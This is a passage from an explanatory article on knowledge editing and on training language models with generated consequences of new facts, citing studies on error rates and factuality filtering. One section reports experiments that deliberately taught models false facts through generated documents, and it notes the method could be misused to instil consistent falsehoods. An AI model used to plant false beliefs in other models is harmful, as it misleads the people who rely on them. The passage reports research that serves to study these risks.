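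### When a new fact contradicts old beliefs

Closure can also make a belief too hard to give up. If a fact is true, any future evidence against it must be misleading. Someone who accepted that consequence could dismiss all later evidence against the fact, a puzzle that Alspector-Kelly describes and Gilbert Harman attributed to Saul Kripke. A model trained on that consequence might likewise treat a correction as an error.

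A model that accepts the correction still has to determine what else to change. Logic can show that beliefs are inconsistent, but not which one to drop. Hase and colleagues argue that knowledge editing faces this old philosophical problem, and that a new fact is often compatible with several possible worlds, as when a reliable source reports that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots.

| Question | If both are American | If both are Canadian |
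|---|---|---|
| What is Obama's nationality? | American | Canadian |
| What is Trudeau's nationality? | American | Canadian |
| What is the capital of Obama's country? | Washington | Ottawa |
| What is the capital of Trudeau's country? | Washington | Ottawa |
| Which old belief is false? | Trudeau is Canadian | Obama is American |

Both sets of answers are consistent with the report, and each keeps one old belief and gives up another. The two people could also both come from a third country. A test that counted only one set as correct would be arbitrary.

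Deductive closure training could mix the two. If the model wrote "Obama is Canadian" and "Trudeau is American" as implications, the consistency step would label both true, because it compares each statement only with the seed. Neither statement follows from the seed, so the optional double-check should discard them. A safer approach is to train only on statements that are true in every remaining possibility, such as "Obama's country and Trudeau's country have the same capital."

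Many updates are easier than this because they include a replacement for the old fact. When we learn who the new prime minister is, we also learn who no longer holds the office. Hase and colleagues give a harder everyday case, in which we learn that the prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street but not where the prime minister lives now. Other consequences are matters of degree. Learning that a new species is a vertebrate should change our estimate of how likely it is to be venomous, but even experts might disagree about how much.

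To get a definite standard, Hase and colleagues built an artificial world in which they could calculate the right degree of belief. They generated 204 million tokens about people and places from Wikidata, with some properties depending on others. For example, a person's place of education affects their likely occupation. They trained a transformer with 83 million weights on this text and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data by counting how often each statement appeared. The Bayesian model calculates the probability of an occupation by considering every possible school:

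p(occupation) = Σ p(occupation | school) × p(school)

Suppose that 60% of the graduates of one school and 10% of the graduates of another are politicians. If an edit gives a person a 0.95 probability of having attended the first school and 0.05 of having attended the second, the probability that the person is a politician should be 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.575. (These numbers are invented.)

The researchers edited the transformer by fine-tuning a small adapter on one new sentence at a time. The table covers the edits that should have changed the most probable answer to a second question about the same subject. It shows how often the transformer's answer matched the Bayesian model's.

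| Question | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 90% | 100% |
| The dependent fact about the same subject | 97% | 1% |
| The edited property, for another subject | 91% | 90% |
| The dependent property, for another subject | 98% | 98% |

The edits worked and did almost no damage to facts about other subjects, but they didn't propagate to related facts. One edit changed where Grace Stone Coates had studied, which should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but the transformer didn't make that change.

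The 1% looks worse than it is because the Bayesian standard is debatable. The formula calculates a person's occupation from their school alone and leaves out sentences in the corpus that directly state the occupation. Someone who had read several times that Coates was a producer could reasonably keep believing it after learning that she went to a different school. It is harder to excuse that, after an edit, the transformer gave the new sentence a high probability but not the same sentence with "is true" added. However, it hadn't learned what such words mean even before the edit, and a larger model might do better.

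Training a model on the consequences of a fact can make the fact harder to revise later. Suppose a developer trains a model on the fact that Robert Sterling runs McDonald's and on 30 of its consequences, and then Sterling resigns. If correcting the original fact doesn't change the answers that depend on it, the developer has to find and correct those too.

### Choosing which consequences to write out

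Even a certain and consistent set of facts has too many consequences to list. Covering only how entities relate to one another would still take a lot of text. A document with 100 entities has 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs and 100 × 99 × 98 / 6 = 161,700 triplets. At 500 words each, covering all the pairs would take about 2.5 million words, and covering all the triplets about 81 million. A document with ten times as many entities has about a hundred times as many pairs and a thousand times as many triplets.

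Hase and colleagues compare this with how people treat surprising news, thinking about it for a while and then moving on because working out every consequence would leave no time for anything else. They recommend that researchers compare editing methods using the same amount of compute. That seems especially important for methods that generate text, since one method may seem better than another only because it generated more.

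Pairs of entities that the source never connects, even indirectly, are easy to rule out because they give a model nothing to infer and may lead it to invent a link. The remaining pairs can be chosen by hyperlinks, as in WRAP++, or by similarity. *It's All Training* gives the model that writes the answers a passage along with the most similar other passage in the collection. This needs one partner per passage, whereas the articles alone would form about 1.7 billion pairs. The paper also covers important subjects in more detail, using every section of about 10,000 central Wikipedia articles but only the introductions of some 40,000 others.

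A 600-million-parameter model trained on this text scored 16 to 17 points higher on multiple-choice tests than models of the same design trained on Wikipedia or educational PDFs. But the generated text differed from those sources in many ways, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of the pairing. Because similar passages tend to cover similar subjects, pairing them may also miss a connection between a personnel file and a contract, which could be what a company most wants its model to know.

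A more direct approach would rank possible consequences by how likely someone is to ask about them and how likely the model is to get them wrong without help. A developer could collect users' questions and drop those the model already answers correctly after training on the source. This would reduce the amount of training text most for facts that connect to familiar entities, since models can sometimes combine those facts on their own.

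### How often the generated text is wrong

Writing out a consequence also introduces errors of reasoning. If each inferred step is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, two steps are both right 81% of the time, and seven steps are all right less than half the time. If the two steps also depend on two independent premises, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that everything is right falls to about 73%. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, though, because a model that misreads a document may repeat the mistake in every text it writes about that document.

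*Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) measured errors in text from the method of the same name, in which a model writes a new document based on an existing one. The researchers sampled 10,000 documents of each kind. Factual accuracy didn't apply to about a third of them, such as personal writing.

| Documents | No factual errors | Factual errors |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 66.74% | 1.81% |
| Generated, smaller experiment | 50.47% | 15.09% |
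| Generated, larger experiment | 59.43% | 8.65% |

The errors included invented football transfers and incorrect company locations. Yang attributes the improvement in the larger experiment to having more original text, which gave the model more knowledge to draw on. The error rates may be higher than for methods such as EntiGraph, because here the model is supposed to write something new instead of explaining the source.

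Rewriting documents can also introduce errors. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) used a model with one billion weights to put documents into new formats, and tested it on 1,000 documents held out from training. Before reinforcement learning, 34.8% of the rewrites were faithful to the source. Reinforcement learning that rewarded quality alone raised this to 55.0%, and adding a reward for faithfulness raised it to 96.1%. SEAL doesn't reward faithfulness, so a false sentence lowers the reward only if it leads to a wrong answer.

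### What false statements do to a model

Models can learn false statements from generated text as readily as true ones. *Believe It or Not* (2025) taught models false facts, such as bad advice about baking cakes, using generated documents that approached each fact from many angles. Generated conversations worked just as well, as long as the model trained on both the user's messages and the replies.

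*Deep Ignorance* (2025) had less success. It trained models on incorrect information about biological threats, in the hope of making the correct information harder to teach them later. This added no convincing benefit to removing dangerous documents from the training data. The paper suggests the incorrect documents may have failed to create coherent false beliefs because their errors had no common structure.

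The two experiments differ in too many ways to compare cleanly, but together they suggest that an isolated error does less harm than one with consistent supporting statements. If so, training on consequences carries a particular risk, because generating consequences from a false seed produces those supporting statements. Akyürek and colleagues acknowledge that their method could perpetuate errors their tests didn't detect, and that someone could use it to deliberately teach a model consistent falsehoods.

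Heavy training on one subject can also affect how a model handles others. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) trained models on 40,000 generated documents (roughly 20 million tokens) about a single false fact. This biased the models' internal states towards the documents' subject. Using fewer documents or mixing in unrelated text reduced the bias, but also affected how well the models learned the fact. Similarly, SEAL's model gradually forgets earlier passages as it learns new ones. The single-sentence edits that Hase and colleagues made barely affected other subjects, so the amount of training probably matters a great deal.

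### Filtering out the errors

The obvious remedy is to remove false statements before training, but it isn't clear how to identify them. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compared several filters. It had models write about people, the plots of books and films, and medical terms, then split the text into single claims. One filter kept the claims that a Wikipedia text supported. Another used a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state and predicts whether a claim is true. A third kept claims at random. The table shows what percentage of Mistral 7B's claims were correct when it then wrote about people, works and terms it hadn't trained on.

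| Training text | Biographies | Plots | Medical terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 13.6% | 34.6% |
| Wikipedia | 54.9% | 34.4% | 56.8% |
| Model's own text, random claims kept | 53.4% | 52.1% | 41.1% |
| Model's own text, claims supported by Wikipedia | 69.5% | 67.5% | 60.9% |
| Model's own text, claims the probe accepted | 76.6% | 70.9% | 68.8% |

The probe worked best even though it accepted more false claims than the Wikipedia check. Training on Wikipedia itself lowered two other models' accuracy about plots, from 28.7% to 21.4% for Gemma and from 47.4% to 25.8% for Llama 2. This is probably because training on unfamiliar facts teaches a model to write claims its earlier training doesn't support, and the model then does the same on other subjects.

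Part of the improvement over the untrained model comes from saying less. With the probe, Mistral's biographies shrank from about 63 claims to about 11, and the model declined to answer 29% of the time, up from 1%. Saying less doesn't explain the differences between the filters, because the researchers kept the number of claims in the training texts equal across filters.

The result is useful for making a model more truthful about what it already knows, but it is a poor guide to adding new facts. A filter based on the model's own beliefs will tend to reject new facts that contradict those beliefs, so deductive closure training fixes the new facts as true. A filter that accepts only what the source supports can confirm that Adam Jacobson was born in the United States, but it will reject the conclusion that his birth country uses the dollar, since the source doesn't mention currency. Checking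 such a conclusion requires one premise from the source and another from existing knowledge. The double-check in deductive closure training can use both, though it also discards many valid statements.
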